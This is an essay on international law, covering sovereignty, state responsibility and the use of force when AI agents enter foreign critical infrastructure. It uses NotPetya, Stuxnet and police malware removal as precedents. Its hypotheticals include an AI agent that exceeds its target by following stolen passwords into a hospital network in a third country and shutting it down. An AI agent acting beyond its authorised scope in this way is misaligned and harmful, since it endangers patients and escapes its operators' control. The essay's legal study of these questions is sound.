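# Sovereignty and jurisdiction when AI agents act on foreign critical infrastructure

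## The international rules that apply when software crosses a border

Suppose an AI agent run from country A enters the network of a water utility in country B and changes a setting on a pump controller. Whose law covers the act, and has country A broken any rule?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions on computers to reach a goal set by its operator. The operator may be a person, a company or a state body, and need not be the developer, the company that trained the model. The controller is operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines. Most governments would count the waterworks as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would endanger essential public services, though each state decides for itself what it designates. Country B, where the affected computer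 is located, is the territorial state. Country A is the acting state. This term covers two rather different situations, one in which A's own organs run the agent and one in which a private operator runs it from A's territory.

No treaty deals specifically with what states do in cyberspace (Haataja, 2024, *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*), so lawyers work from general rules that courts and governments developed around ships, aircraft and soldiers. A UN expert group accepted in 2013 that those rules apply, and later UN reports repeated it. Governments agree on this but disagree about how the rules apply. A UN working group met from 2021 to 2025 and left several of the main disputes open, according to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a history of the group.

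### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, things and events. Lawyers divide it into the power to make law, the power to try cases in court, and the power to carry out the law through acts such as search, arrest, seizure or altering a computer. The third power is called enforcement jurisdiction.

States can fairly easily extend their laws and their courts' authority across borders. Country B can make it a crime to tamper with computers on its territory, wherever the intruder is, because the harm occurs there. Country A can punish what people do from its own territory. A third state may also have jurisdiction if the operator is its citizen. One change to one controller can therefore be a crime under the laws of three states at once, and such overlap is normal. Whether the operator ever appears before B's courts usually depends on A's willingness to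 extradite.

A state's power to enforce its laws normally stops at its border. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The court allowed the prosecution but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. So B's police may not log in to a server in A to seize the agent's records, and A's police may not log in to B's controller to restore the setting, unless the other state consents. Police removal of malware from foreign computers, a later case, depends on that exception.

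Delegating the work to software doesn't change this. Michael Schmitt, an international lawyer, gives an example in his chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021). A police force has an autonomous tool that activates when it detects criminal activity and tries to break into the computers behind it, to disable them or collect evidence. If those computers are in another state that has not consented, the police have violated its sovereignty by doing something there that only the local authorities may do or permit.

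### The test for a wrongful act

Country B's prosecutors may well be able to charge a crime, but a separate test determines whether country A has broken international law. That test comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Lawyers mostly treat the text as a reliable statement of customary law. Under Article 2, a state breaks international law when an act or failure to act is attributable to it and breaches an obligation it owes. Even then, the state may have an excuse, such as necessity or the right to take countermeasures, both of which arise with Japan's law on disabling foreign servers.

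Legal attribution depends on the relation between the state and whoever runs the agent. The conduct of an army unit or intelligence service counts as the state's own, as does that of a private group acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a company in country A releases an agent for its own purposes, the agent's actions are not attributable to A, though A may have failed in its own duty to stop the harm. Technical attribution means finding out from evidence which machines, model and people carried out an operation, and autonomy can make this harder. Schmitt argues in Liivoja and Väljataga that autonomy does not change legal attribution. If a military unit launches the agent, the operation is attributable to the unit's state, even if no one in the unit could have foreseen what the agent would do.

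International law has no general requirement of intent. The Commission left the matter to each rule. The rule against genocide requires a specific intent, while many other rules require none. The Commission wrote, in a line that Haataja quotes, that where a rule has no mental element, "it is only the act of a State that matters, independently of any intention".

Article 2 does not require damage either. A state that sends a military aircraft through foreign airspace without permission commits a wrong even if the aircraft touches nothing. Damage matters afterwards, when the two states work out what reparation is due. It also matters where a particular rule is breached only if there is some harmful effect. States disagree about whether the rule on sovereignty requires such an effect in cyberspace.

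A state can violate another state's sovereignty without intending to, and this rule is harsh on states that use AI agents. If a state sends an autonomous tool to map a foreign system, wanting only information, and the tool unexpectedly damages the system, Schmitt thinks the state has violated sovereignty, even if it made an honest mistake about the facts. The reasoning is that no reparation is due without a wrongful act, so excusing the mistake would leave the victim to pay for damage caused by a tool that another state chose to release.

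Some would be less strict. Schmitt reports the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's point that human rights law and the law of armed conflict excuse an honest and reasonable mistake, though whether the same applies to sovereignty is unsettled. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, go further. They write that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, and they doubt that it covers an agent's unpredictable actions. That seems about right for a state's duty to restrain private operators, since a state cannot take precautions against harm that nobody could foresee. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's text when the state's own organs run the agent.

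### Sovereignty and the Tallinn Manual

The obligation that country A has most plausibly breached is the duty to respect B's sovereignty, meaning B's supreme authority over its own territory and the computers on it. Lawyers usually start from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which nineteen experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia restated the law on cyber operations. The manual is not binding, but governments and scholars refer to it in their arguments. Rule 4 forbids a state to conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, but it does not define a violation. The commentary explains what counts as one, and *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2017), by Schmitt and Vihul, two of the experts, summarises that commentary.

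One ground for a violation is infringement of territorial integrity, which the experts assessed by analogy with physical intrusions. A remote operation qualifies if it has physical consequences. It also qualifies if someone has to repair or replace hardware to get a system working again, because servers that will never run again are as useless to their owner as servers that burned down. In a large-scale example, the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco affected 35,000 computers, and the company had to replace hard drives. The experts' views varied on lesser losses of function. A controller that works again once an engineer reloads its software would be one of these disputed cases.

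The other ground is interference with, or usurpation of, an inherently governmental function, and it requires no damage. Elections, tax collection, diplomacy and law enforcement are the standard examples. Schmitt defines such functions as those that only a state may perform or authorise others to perform. It isn't obvious that supplying water qualifies, because private companies do it in many places. Schmitt leaves university education off the list for the same reason. However, in a 2019 paper for Chatham House, Harriet Moynihan argues that the state has exclusive authority over critical infrastructure in general, even where private firms own and run it, so an attack on it probably affects the state's sovereign functions.

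If the agent burns out the pump's motor or damages the controller beyond repair, country A has violated B's sovereignty under the Tallinn test. If the agent changes a setting but the pump keeps running, or closes a security hole and makes the pump run better, B has a very weak claim on territorial grounds. B would then have to show that A took over a function that belongs to B's government.

### Whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach

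The United Kingdom holds that a state targeted by a foreign cyber operation has no legal claim based on sovereignty alone. Jeremy Wright, then Attorney General, said in a 2018 speech that sovereignty is fundamental to the international order, but that one cannot derive from it a specific prohibition on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. The government's position was that there is "no such rule as a matter of current international law". When NATO's doctrine for cyberspace operations took the opposite view in 2020, Britain entered a reservation.

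*Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), by the American lawyers Corn and Taylor, gives the fullest argument for something like the British view. Both wrote in a personal capacity. One was serving at US Cyber Command, and the other had been a senior civilian lawyer at the Defense Department. They begin with another passage of the *Lotus* judgment, which lawyers read to mean that states are free to act unless a treaty or custom forbids it, and they find too little custom to establish a prohibition. States have always spied inside one another's territory and punished the spies they catch, yet on Corn and Taylor's account international law does not forbid espionage as such. Sovereignty has also produced different rules for air, sea and space. A state needs consent to enter foreign airspace, but ships may often pass through foreign territorial waters, and satellites may pass over any country.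 Corn and Taylor infer that sovereignty is a principle which states adapt to each domain, and that states have not yet worked out its consequences for networks. They also worry that a strict rule would shield the servers that the terrorist group ISIS used in many countries.

In their reply in the same symposium, Schmitt and Vihul point out that the International Court of Justice has found violations of sovereignty as such, without also finding a use of force or an intervention. Their examples are the court's 1949 ruling on British minesweeping in Albanian waters and its 2015 ruling on Nicaragua's digging of channels and military presence on Costa Rican territory. Corn and Taylor had already argued that such cases are different because they involved a substantial military presence, far beyond anything a hacker does. Schmitt and Vihul also think that a rule allowing states to disrupt terrorists'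 servers abroad would be available to every government, however it defines terrorism, and they cite the open-ended definition in China's 2015 counterterrorism law.

Schmitt and Vihul have the stronger reading of the court cases. The judges found that states had violated sovereignty, which is hard to explain if sovereignty prohibits nothing. But those cases concern ships and soldiers, so they don't settle what customary international law forbids inside a network when nothing breaks. Schmitt and Vihul more or less concede this, saying that the Manual deliberately left the point for states to clarify.

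France's position is the furthest from Britain's. In 2019 its Ministry of the Armies treated as a breach of sovereignty any state cyberattack on French digital systems, and any effects that a state produces on French territory by digital means. The Cyber Law Toolkit, a public database of national positions, quotes the French test as "any unauthorised penetration" by a state of the victim's systems, and records similar wording from Iran. The African Union's Common African Position of January 2024, which Gronke and Steinbrecher describe as representing 55 member states, likewise holds that any unauthorised access by a state to infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful, with no minimum of harm. This rule resembles trespass and has a practical advantage, since the victim need not prove any effects, but it also covers a great deal of ordinary espionage. Schmitt suspects that other states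 will avoid it for fear of outlawing their own operations.

Some states fall between these poles, accepting a rule but attaching a threshold. Germany and the Netherlands have expressly endorsed the Tallinn test, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit. According to Haataja, New Zealand accepts the rule but does not consider every unauthorised intrusion a breach, or even every cyber activity with effects on another state's territory. A threshold reserves the rule for serious cases and leaves room for intelligence work, but nobody has said precisely how much effect is enough.

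The United States has not committed to a position on whether sovereignty is a binding rule. A 2017 Defense Department memorandum treated it as a principle only, and in 2020 the department's general counsel expressed some sympathy with the British view without adopting it. Haataja reports that the United States has since departed from the memorandum's approach. Schmitt and Vihul say some states hesitate in this way because they value their own freedom to operate abroad more than the protection a rule would give them at home, which would fit a country with as many cyber operations as the United States.

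Haataja tests the positions by applying them to Stuxnet, the malicious program, reportedly American and Israeli, that damaged about 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant and was discovered in 2010. Stuxnet involved no AI model, but it ran without real-time human control and spread to computers in other countries, where it had no effect. Each of those stray copies violated a state's sovereignty under the French and Iranian test, but none did under New Zealand's. On the British view, there would be a breach only if the operation involved force or coercion.

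For an agent that country A's own organs run, the positions lead to roughly these results:

| Position | States | The agent only inspects the controller | The agent installs a patch that works | The agent ruins the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate rule | United Kingdom | No breach | No breach | Breach only if A used force or coercion |
| Rule with a threshold | Germany, Netherlands, New Zealand | Probably no breach | Unsettled | Breach |
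| Any unauthorised access | France, Iran, African Union | Breach | Breach | Breach |

### National positions of 2025 and 2026

The UN working group finished in 2025 without resolving whether sovereignty is a stand-alone binding rule. Gronke and Steinbrecher list Austria, Brazil, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and Switzerland among the states that argued it is, and Israel among those that did not want the group's reports to settle the question. All the states could accept that sovereignty applies to their activities in cyberspace and to their jurisdiction over infrastructure on their territory. They also agreed that conduct short of force may be contrary to "other principles of international law, such as State sovereignty". That wording is compatible with both the British view that sovereignty is not a stand-alone rule and the French view that it is.

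Governments have continued to publish their positions. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released theirs shortly before the final session. According to the trade outlet ComplexDiscovery, Belgium followed in 2025 and Slovenia in 2026, and Estonia plans to revise its paper. The outlet also reports that only five NATO members have no position, either of their own or through the European Union. The EU told the opening session of the UN's new permanent forum in 2026 that more than 100 states had published views, alone or jointly. That count is weak evidence of agreement on the threshold, since a state can join a common declaration without taking a position on it.

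*China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age*, a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper dated 22 July 2026, says that AI lowers the threshold for cyberattacks and conflict between countries. It calls on states to respect one another's "digital sovereignty", including each country's right to choose its own AI technologies. It also declares that no country shall sabotage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means, including energy, transport, water and finance. The paper does not discuss AI agents specifically, and it does not address entering a system without doing harm.

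Specialists disagree about whether AI calls for different law. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) summarises a November 2025 workshop at which some participants held that existing rules generally suffice because AI changes cyber operations in degree, not in kind. Others answered that the scale and frequency of operations may exceed states' capacity to cope. The participants mainly discussed warfare, but their disagreement also matters in peacetime. The test for a wrongful act works the same way for an agent as for a human hacker, but a threshold that weighs the effects of each intrusion separately seems inadequate if an agent can make ten thousand trivial intrusions in an afternoon.

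### Non-intervention and the element of coercion

Nobody disputes the existence of Britain's preferred rule, the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. The International Court of Justice gave the ban its modern form in 1986, in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Interference breaks the rule only if it concerns a matter that a state may decide freely, such as its political or economic system or its foreign policy, and uses coercion, which the court called the very essence of prohibited intervention.

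They did not define coercion, and governments still haven't agreed on a definition. The Dutch government defines it as compelling a state to take a course of action it would not otherwise choose. Haataja reports that most of the Tallinn experts took a similar view and distinguished coercion from mere influence, such as criticism or propaganda. A minority thought that a state's loss of control over the matter in question was enough, and Australia's official position leans toward that view.

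Schmitt shows that whether a state has intervened depends heavily on its purpose. Suppose a state covertly uses autonomous ransomware against another country's only international port. It has intervened if it wants to leave the victim no choice but to send its trade through the attacker's own logistics network, because that forces a change of trade policy. It has not intervened if it only wants money, even though the damage to the port might be identical. A state therefore cannot intervene by accident, though it can violate sovereignty that way. The NotPetya attack also raises the question of the use of force, the gravest category, which again depends mainly on an operation's scale and effects.

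Suppose country A's agent finds a dangerous flaw in B's pump controller and repairs it without being asked. A is not forcing any decision on B's government, so under the majority definition there is no coercion and therefore no intervention. But A has entered a computer on B's territory without consent and changed how it works, which France and the African Union would call a violation of sovereignty. The Tallinn experts' second ground might also apply, if deciding what software the waterworks runs is part of B's public functions.

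B could try to argue coercion under the wider definition, since it has lost control of what runs on its own equipment. But it would still have to prove that A meant to take that control away, which will be hard if A tells B's engineers what it changed and how to reverse it. The British position therefore restricts well-meaning intruders no more than it restricts spies, a consequence its defenders seldom discuss. B could prosecute whoever ran the agent if it caught them, but it would have no claim against A.

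### The UN cyber norms on critical infrastructure

Eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour in cyberspace supplement the binding rules. UN experts agreed on them in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them. A state does not commit a wrongful act merely by disregarding one of these norms. Four of them, in paragraph 13 of the experts' report, are relevant to the waterworks.

Under norm (c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means. Some governments think the norm reflects a binding duty of due diligence, which would require a state to take feasible steps against serious harm to others once it knows of the harm. Gronke and Steinbrecher count France, Japan, Denmark and Thailand among these governments, while the United Kingdom preferred to discuss the subject under the voluntary norms. By definition, only a state or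 an international organisation can commit an "internationally wrongful act", so the norm, read literally, does not cover a private company in country A whose agent strays into country B's network, even though this is the case where B most needs A's help.

Norm (f) is the norm governments quote most often about attacks on infrastructure. As Chatham House reproduces it, the norm asks states not to carry out or knowingly back cyber activity that breaches their existing legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs" its service to the public. Because the norm covers only activity that breaches existing obligations, a government that sees no breach of sovereignty in an intrusion can say that the norm does not apply. The norm also requires harm. If A's agent repairs the controller and the repair works, there is no damage or impairment. If the repair fails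 and the pump stops, there is impairment, but nobody intended it, and it is open to argument whether "intentionally" applies to impairment as well as damage.

Under norm (g), each state, here country B, should take appropriate measures to protect its own critical infrastructure from cyber threats. Even if B has badly neglected this and the flaw in the controller is years old, the norm gives no other state a right to do so on B's behalf.

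Under norm (h), states should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious cyber attack. They should also respond to appropriate requests to curb such activity coming from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty. In this example, country B has not asked for help and may not know about the flaw, and there may be no attack under way. Country A could warn B and offer a fix, which is encouraged by another of the eleven norms, on the responsible reporting of vulnerabilities. If A sends the agent in without asking, norm (h) does not authorise the repair, though norm (f) does not clearly forbid it.

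## NotPetya: state responsibility for damage beyond the target

On 27 June 2017, NotPetya began destroying data on computers across Ukraine. It soon reached shipping lines, factories and hospitals in countries that had no part in Russia's conflict with Ukraine. Britain, the United States and others blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU. NotPetya used no AI and spread by fixed rules, but it is still the main precedent for state software that damages systems its operators probably did not mean to hit, which is a large part of the worry about AI agents.

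### How NotPetya spread

The attackers began with M.E.Doc, a tax program. Ukrainian companies that worked with the government could choose between only two such programs, according to Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp's (2023) case history of the attack. The attackers put a backdoor into M.E.Doc's update process, so the malware arrived with an ordinary update.

NotPetya spread from the first computer through the local network using EternalBlue and login details taken from the memory of infected machines. EternalBlue is a technique for breaking into Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had kept to itself until a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. NotPetya then encrypted the infected machines' drives and displayed a ransom demand. The demand was probably a disguise, since nobody knows of a key that could have restored the data.

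NotPetya spread through internal networks, not over the open internet. Its developers probably designed it this way to keep the attack on target, according to Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in the Cyber Law Toolkit. But multinational companies' internal networks extended beyond Ukraine, so the infection spread from their Ukrainian offices to branches worldwide. Other companies were infected through private connections to infected networks.

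The ransomware WannaCry had used EternalBlue about six weeks earlier. It spread over the internet by itself and used no AI either. Alston & Bird's *EU Announces First Sanctions Under EU Cyber Sanctions Regime* reports that the EU later sanctioned a North Korean company, Chosun Expo, for its part in that attack. WannaCry matters to the legal argument about NotPetya because, after May 2017, anyone using EternalBlue had fair warning of how far an attack using it could spread.

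In Ukraine, NotPetya disrupted banks, power companies, airports and the metro, and took Chernobyl's radiation monitoring system offline. IBTimes UK reported that it spread to 64 other countries. The Danish shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). A port in Mumbai stopped work. Russia's largest oil producer, Rosneft, was also among the victims, which fits the view that the attackers had lost control of the malware's spread.

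The harm NotPetya did to Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group, is the closest parallel to what a stray AI agent might do. The group runs two hospitals and dozens of smaller sites. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, Heritage Valley lost computer systems, including those for cardiology, radiology and surgery, for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month.

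Most accounts put the worldwide loss above $10 billion. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp attribute that figure to the White House, but the government release they cite gives only "billions". According to Axios, the security company ESET placed 80 per cent of the damage in Ukraine. Minárik gives the same percentage as a share of affected systems, which is a different measure because losing one shipping company's computers may cost more than losing those of a thousand small firms.

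### Blame, sanctions and indictments

Britain attributed NotPetya to the Russian military on 15 February 2018. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* identified Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the primary targets and attributed the program's further spread to its "indiscriminate design". The minister, Lord Ahmad, called the release reckless and said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty. Hours later the White House also called the attack reckless and indiscriminate, and promised "international consequences". Russia denied involvement and called the accusations "Russophobic", as VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* reports.

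Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Ukraine, Denmark, Lithuania and Estonia joined in, and Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland issued supporting statements. Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp found that only Estonia, and later the EU, directly mentioned international law when condemning the attack, and that no government invoked the ban on the use of force.

So governments were willing to assign blame for damage in third countries even when it was unintended. Britain accepted that Ukraine was the target and still blamed Russia for the damage elsewhere. It called the release of the malware "reckless" but did not allege that Russia had breached a legal duty owed to Britain. Lord Ahmad mentioned only Ukraine's sovereignty, although British companies were among the victims. Later that year the Attorney General denied that sovereignty is a separate rule. NotPetya is good evidence that states will blame one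 another for software that spreads by accident, but much weaker evidence that they consider such spread a breach of international law.

The sanctions that followed did not settle the question of state responsibility either. In March 2018 the United States sanctioned the GRU, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury held the Russian military directly responsible for NotPetya in *Treasury Sanctions Russian Cyber Actors for Interference with the 2016 U.S. Elections*. The EU used its cyber sanctions for the first time in July 2020, against six people and three organisations, over NotPetya, WannaCry and other operations. Its diplomatic service, the EEAS, stressed in *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020) that such measures are distinct from attributing responsibility to a state.

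In October 2020 a federal grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six GRU officers on charges that included computer fraud, wire fraud and damaging protected computers. Three victims named in the indictment, including Heritage Valley, had together lost nearly $1 billion. To prove the charges, prosecutors did not have to show that Russia as a state had broken international law. All six men lived in Russia, so a trial was unlikely.

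Companies sought compensation from their insurers. The drug maker Merck claimed $699 million from eight insurers, which relied on a policy exclusion for "hostile/warlike action". A New Jersey appeals court rejected that defence in May 2023 (Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The two sides settled confidentially before the state's supreme court could rule (Insurance Journal, 2024, *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack*). The judges were interpreting a contract, not the UN Charter. Even so, the insurers argued that the attack was warlike, which no government had done.

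### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another. This covers armed force and, according to *Scenario 17* of the CCDCOE's Cyber Law Toolkit, operations of comparable scale and effects. A cyber operation that makes aircraft crash would qualify. Most state cyber operations do not have such effects, and lawyers disagree about how far the rule extends beyond injury and physical damage.

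According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, a growing number of governments accept that harm to data and computer networks can count as a use of force if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Norway would also include digital sabotage that causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation, which might well describe NotPetya. Buchan, an international lawyer at the University of Reading, thinks Norway's reading is too broad, because the UN Charter's ban on force is aimed at violence and other rules cover economic harm.

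An armed attack is more serious than a use of force, and on the usual view only an armed attack permits a state to use force in self-defence under Article 51. In the *Nicaragua* case, the International Court of Justice distinguished the two by their scale and effects. The United States has long held the minority view that any unlawful use of force may justify self-defence.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* applies these tests to a power grid. Hackers working for one state's intelligence service tamper with control computers before they are delivered to another state's electricity company. The hackers later cut power to tens of thousands of homes, some for days. The outage causes hardship and economic loss, but nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks. The analysts doubt that this is a use of force. They think the lack of destruction counts strongly against calling it an armed attack, though some of the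 Tallinn experts would have accepted that severe effects on critical infrastructure are enough, even without destruction.

A claim of self-defence would fail in any case, because the victim discovers who was behind the outage only after its engineers have restored the power, when there is no attack left to repel. The victim also cannot rely on a special rule protecting critical infrastructure, because the analysts find that no such binding rule has emerged. It can still complain to the UN Security Council and use any remedies that apply to lesser breaches.

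NotPetya permanently destroyed data on a much larger scale, but American prosecutors alleged only a threat to public health, not deaths. It therefore fell short of an armed attack on most readings, and it is doubtful whether it was a use of force. A breach of sovereignty is easier to establish. ICDS (2018) reports Schmitt's view that malware which destroyed or altered data violated the sovereignty of Ukraine and the other affected countries.

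### Intention and the use of force

Even if NotPetya had been destructive enough to count as force, it would be unclear whether Russia had used force against Denmark or the United States, which it probably never meant to hit. Most writers on the subject think that a breach of Article 2(4) requires intention. Buchan distinguishes three kinds of intent they might mean. Specific intent is intent to use force against the particular target hit. Hostile intent is intent to use force against the state hit, even if the attacker hits the wrong target there. General intent is intent to use force against somebody, whoever is actually hit. Russia would be responsible for using force against the countries NotPetya reached by accident only if general intent were enough.

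Most writers on the question think that a use of force under Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires hostile intent. They argue that the article grew out of the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of national policy, and that a state cannot pursue a policy by accident. They also treat force as a kind of intervention, which requires coercion, and find unintentional coercion absurd. Finally, they argue that a threat of force requires intention, and that a use of force should too because Article 2(4) bans both in the same sentence.

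Buchan replies that the Charter forbids much more than war, that the rule on force concerns violence while the rule on intervention concerns coercion, and that a threat and an act can have different elements. These replies are fair, but they show only that intention isn't necessarily required.

State practice on whether a state must have hostile intent to breach the ban on force is limited and supports either view. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, the United States relied on an outdated map and bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. China protested at a violation of its sovereignty but did not invoke the ban on force. Those who think intent is required infer that China saw no breach of the ban because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia. Buchan points to China's statement that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not", and to Russian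 and Iraqi complaints that it violated the UN Charter.

Two other disputes also leave it unclear whether fault matters. After the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down in 1988, Iran argued that even if the mistake was genuine, it was negligent enough to be unlawful, which suggests that fault mattered. Nigeria told the International Court of Justice that any occupation of Cameroonian territory resulted from an honest belief or a reasonable mistake. The court settled the border without ruling on that defence.

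Buchan's better evidence comes from governments' recent papers on cyber operations, none of which makes intention or negligence a condition of a breach. That omission proves little by itself, but Australia and New Zealand expressly consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. The words "or reasonably expected" would be unnecessary if only intended effects counted.

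### Foreseeability as the standard

Buchan would ask whether the state caused the harm rather than whether it intended it. The factual part of this test requires that the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct, which is usually easy to show. Heritage Valley's systems would have kept running if NotPetya had not been released. The legal part excludes consequences too remote for the state to be fairly blamed for them. For this part, Norway looks for a direct link between operation and harm, while the United States asks whether the harm was a proximate result. Buchan finds directness too narrow for software whose effects spread, and proximity too vague.

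Buchan prefers a test of reasonable foreseeability, under which a state is responsible for effects that a reasonable state in the same position would have expected in the ordinary course of events. This is close to negligence but stricter, because it doesn't require a failure to take reasonable precautions. A state that took every precaution is still responsible if a reasonable state would have expected the harm anyway.

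Testing therefore matters a great deal for AI systems. If a state releases software without reasonable confidence about which systems it may attack or whether it can spread, Buchan would treat almost everything it does as foreseeable. The same goes for software that was sent only to copy data but deletes files or shuts down a network on its own. The Hugging Face intrusion, a later case, made that possibility much less hypothetical. Interference by a third party breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, for example because the hacking technique was unprecedented. If a technician accidentally lets a program like Stuxnet out of a sealed plant, Buchan holds the state that planted it responsible for damage elsewhere, because the escape of a hidden virus is foreseeable even when its makers have tried to prevent it.

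Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, reaches a similar position because intent is difficult to prove. The behaviour of an AI system may arise from a mixture of training data, algorithms and network conditions that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. A rule that depends on what someone intended may then require information that doesn't exist.

The damage NotPetya caused outside Ukraine was fairly clearly foreseeable. Its makers released a self-copying program through tax software that foreign companies' Ukrainian offices also used. Many victims had failed to install a Microsoft patch available since March, but that hardly weakens the case for Russia's responsibility, because WannaCry had shown only weeks earlier how many machines were unpatched.

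An AI agent makes the test harder to apply because the result depends heavily on how precisely one describes the harm. It is always foreseeable that an agent with broad access might damage something, so a description that broad brings Buchan's standard close to strict liability, which Buchan rejects. A narrow description, such as the agent stopping a particular hospital by a particular route, would excuse nearly every accident, because harm that specific is almost never foreseeable. The sensible level is probably somewhere between, such as "this agent may follow working passwords into networks outside its target". No court has yet chosen a level of description for agents.

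### Whether an honest error excuses a state

Buchan and Marques argue that acting honestly does not excuse a state if the harm was foreseeable. Schmitt is stricter about sovereignty, holding that even an unexpected effect can violate it. By contrast, those who require hostile intent for a use of force hold that a state whose agent strays into a country it meant to leave alone has not used force against that country, however careless the state was.

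An intermediate view would excuse a mistake that was both honest and reasonable. It has some support in the law of self-defence, where the Tallinn Manual judges a state's belief that it is under attack by the information available at the time. If an autonomous defence system mistook a harmless scan for an attack and struck back, its state could argue that it had trained and tested the system properly. But a reasonable fear of attack doesn't excuse a different kind of error, such as an agent moving from its target into a third country's network. The Articles on State Responsibility also excuse a breach forced on a state by an unforeseen event beyond its control, unless the state helped cause the event or assumed the risk of it. Releasing an agent that chooses its own route looks very much like assuming that risk.

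The case for leniency is stronger when a state is accused of unlawful force than when it is accused of violating sovereignty. An accusation of unlawful force is among the gravest a state can make, and it seems excessive when a well-tested system fails in a way nobody predicted. But the victim cannot know another government's intentions, and a rule that required intent would let a state blame its software whenever an operation went wrong. Foreseeability is the better standard because there can at least be evidence of it, such as test records and the agent's permissions. However, the acting state holds those records, so the victim may never see them.

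### An example: one server and a hospital network

Suppose country A's intelligence service sends an AI agent to disable one server that a criminal group uses in country B. On the server, the agent finds working passwords for a hospital network in neighbouring country C. It concludes that the group keeps backups on that network, so it logs in and shuts the network down. Doctors lose access to patient records and scans for a week, roughly as happened at Heritage Valley, but no patient is harmed.

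The shutdown is country A's act because A's service ran the agent, and a state is responsible for its bodies even when they exceed their instructions. A did not intervene in C's affairs, since it was not trying to coerce C. On the French view, A violated C's sovereignty as soon as the agent logged in. Under the Tallinn test, it is uncertain whether A violated C's sovereignty, because the hospital recovered its systems without replacing them. As in the power-grid scenario, the lack of physical harm makes it doubtful that the shutdown was a use of force.

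Suppose that two patients die because surgeons could not see their scans. Physical harm to people can amount to force, though Buchan would also require the harm to be sufficiently serious. If force requires specific or hostile intent, A has still not used force against C, because it did not intend to harm C. If general intent is enough, A has used force against C only if it meant disabling the server in B as a use of force, which is unlikely for one criminal server.

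Under a foreseeability test, the result depends on A's preparation. If A gave the agent no limits on the networks it could enter, or never tested what it did with stray passwords, the shutdown was foreseeable, and so was harm to patients once a hospital's systems went down. If A had tested for this and blocked all connections outside B, but the agent got through an unknown flaw, A would probably not have breached the ban on force. A strict directness requirement might exclude the deaths in both cases, because they resulted from the outage and not from anything the agent did to a patient.

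Country C would have a weak claim to self-defence. Two deaths may not amount to an armed attack, and C's own engineers can stop the agent by cutting the hospital's connection. If A has already shut the agent down and told C what happened, C has no attack left to repel. C can demand that A stop and pay for the damage, and below the level of armed attack its remedies are much the same whether A used force or only violated sovereignty. C therefore loses little by failing to prove force if it shares the French view of sovereignty, but if it shares the British view, the standard for accidental force could decide whether it has any claim against A.

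## Police removal of malware from computers in other countries

Police have removed malware from hundreds of thousands of computers abroad, usually without the owners' knowledge. French gendarmes did this in 2019 without asking most of the governments concerned. In 2024, France let each government decide whether to allow the removal of different malware. Neither operation used AI or concentrated on critical infrastructure. They are still the best precedents for an AI agent that enters a foreign system to repair it, because no damage by the police has been reported and the dispute is therefore almost entirely about permission.

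### Retadup and Emotet

Retadup was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread mostly through USB drives, and its creators used it mainly to mine a cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Each infected computer contacted a command server for instructions every 30 seconds. Together the infected machines formed a botnet, a network that one controller can direct.

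The Czech antivirus company Avast began watching the Retadup worm closely in March 2019. According to its *Putting an end to Retadup*, Avast found a design flaw that would let whoever controlled the command server neutralise the worm on every machine that contacted it. Most of the servers were in France, so Avast took its plan to the National Gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. The gendarmes obtained a copy of the server's disk from the hosting company, and Avast tested the method on its own machines. Both had to work in secret because the worm's authors might have pushed ransomware to all their victims if they had realised they were about to lose control. A prosecutor approved the plan in July, and the gendarmes replaced the criminals' server with their own. Several thousand infected machines contacted it in the first second. The FBI took down the servers in the United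 States, and by 8 July the worm's authors had lost control of the botnet.

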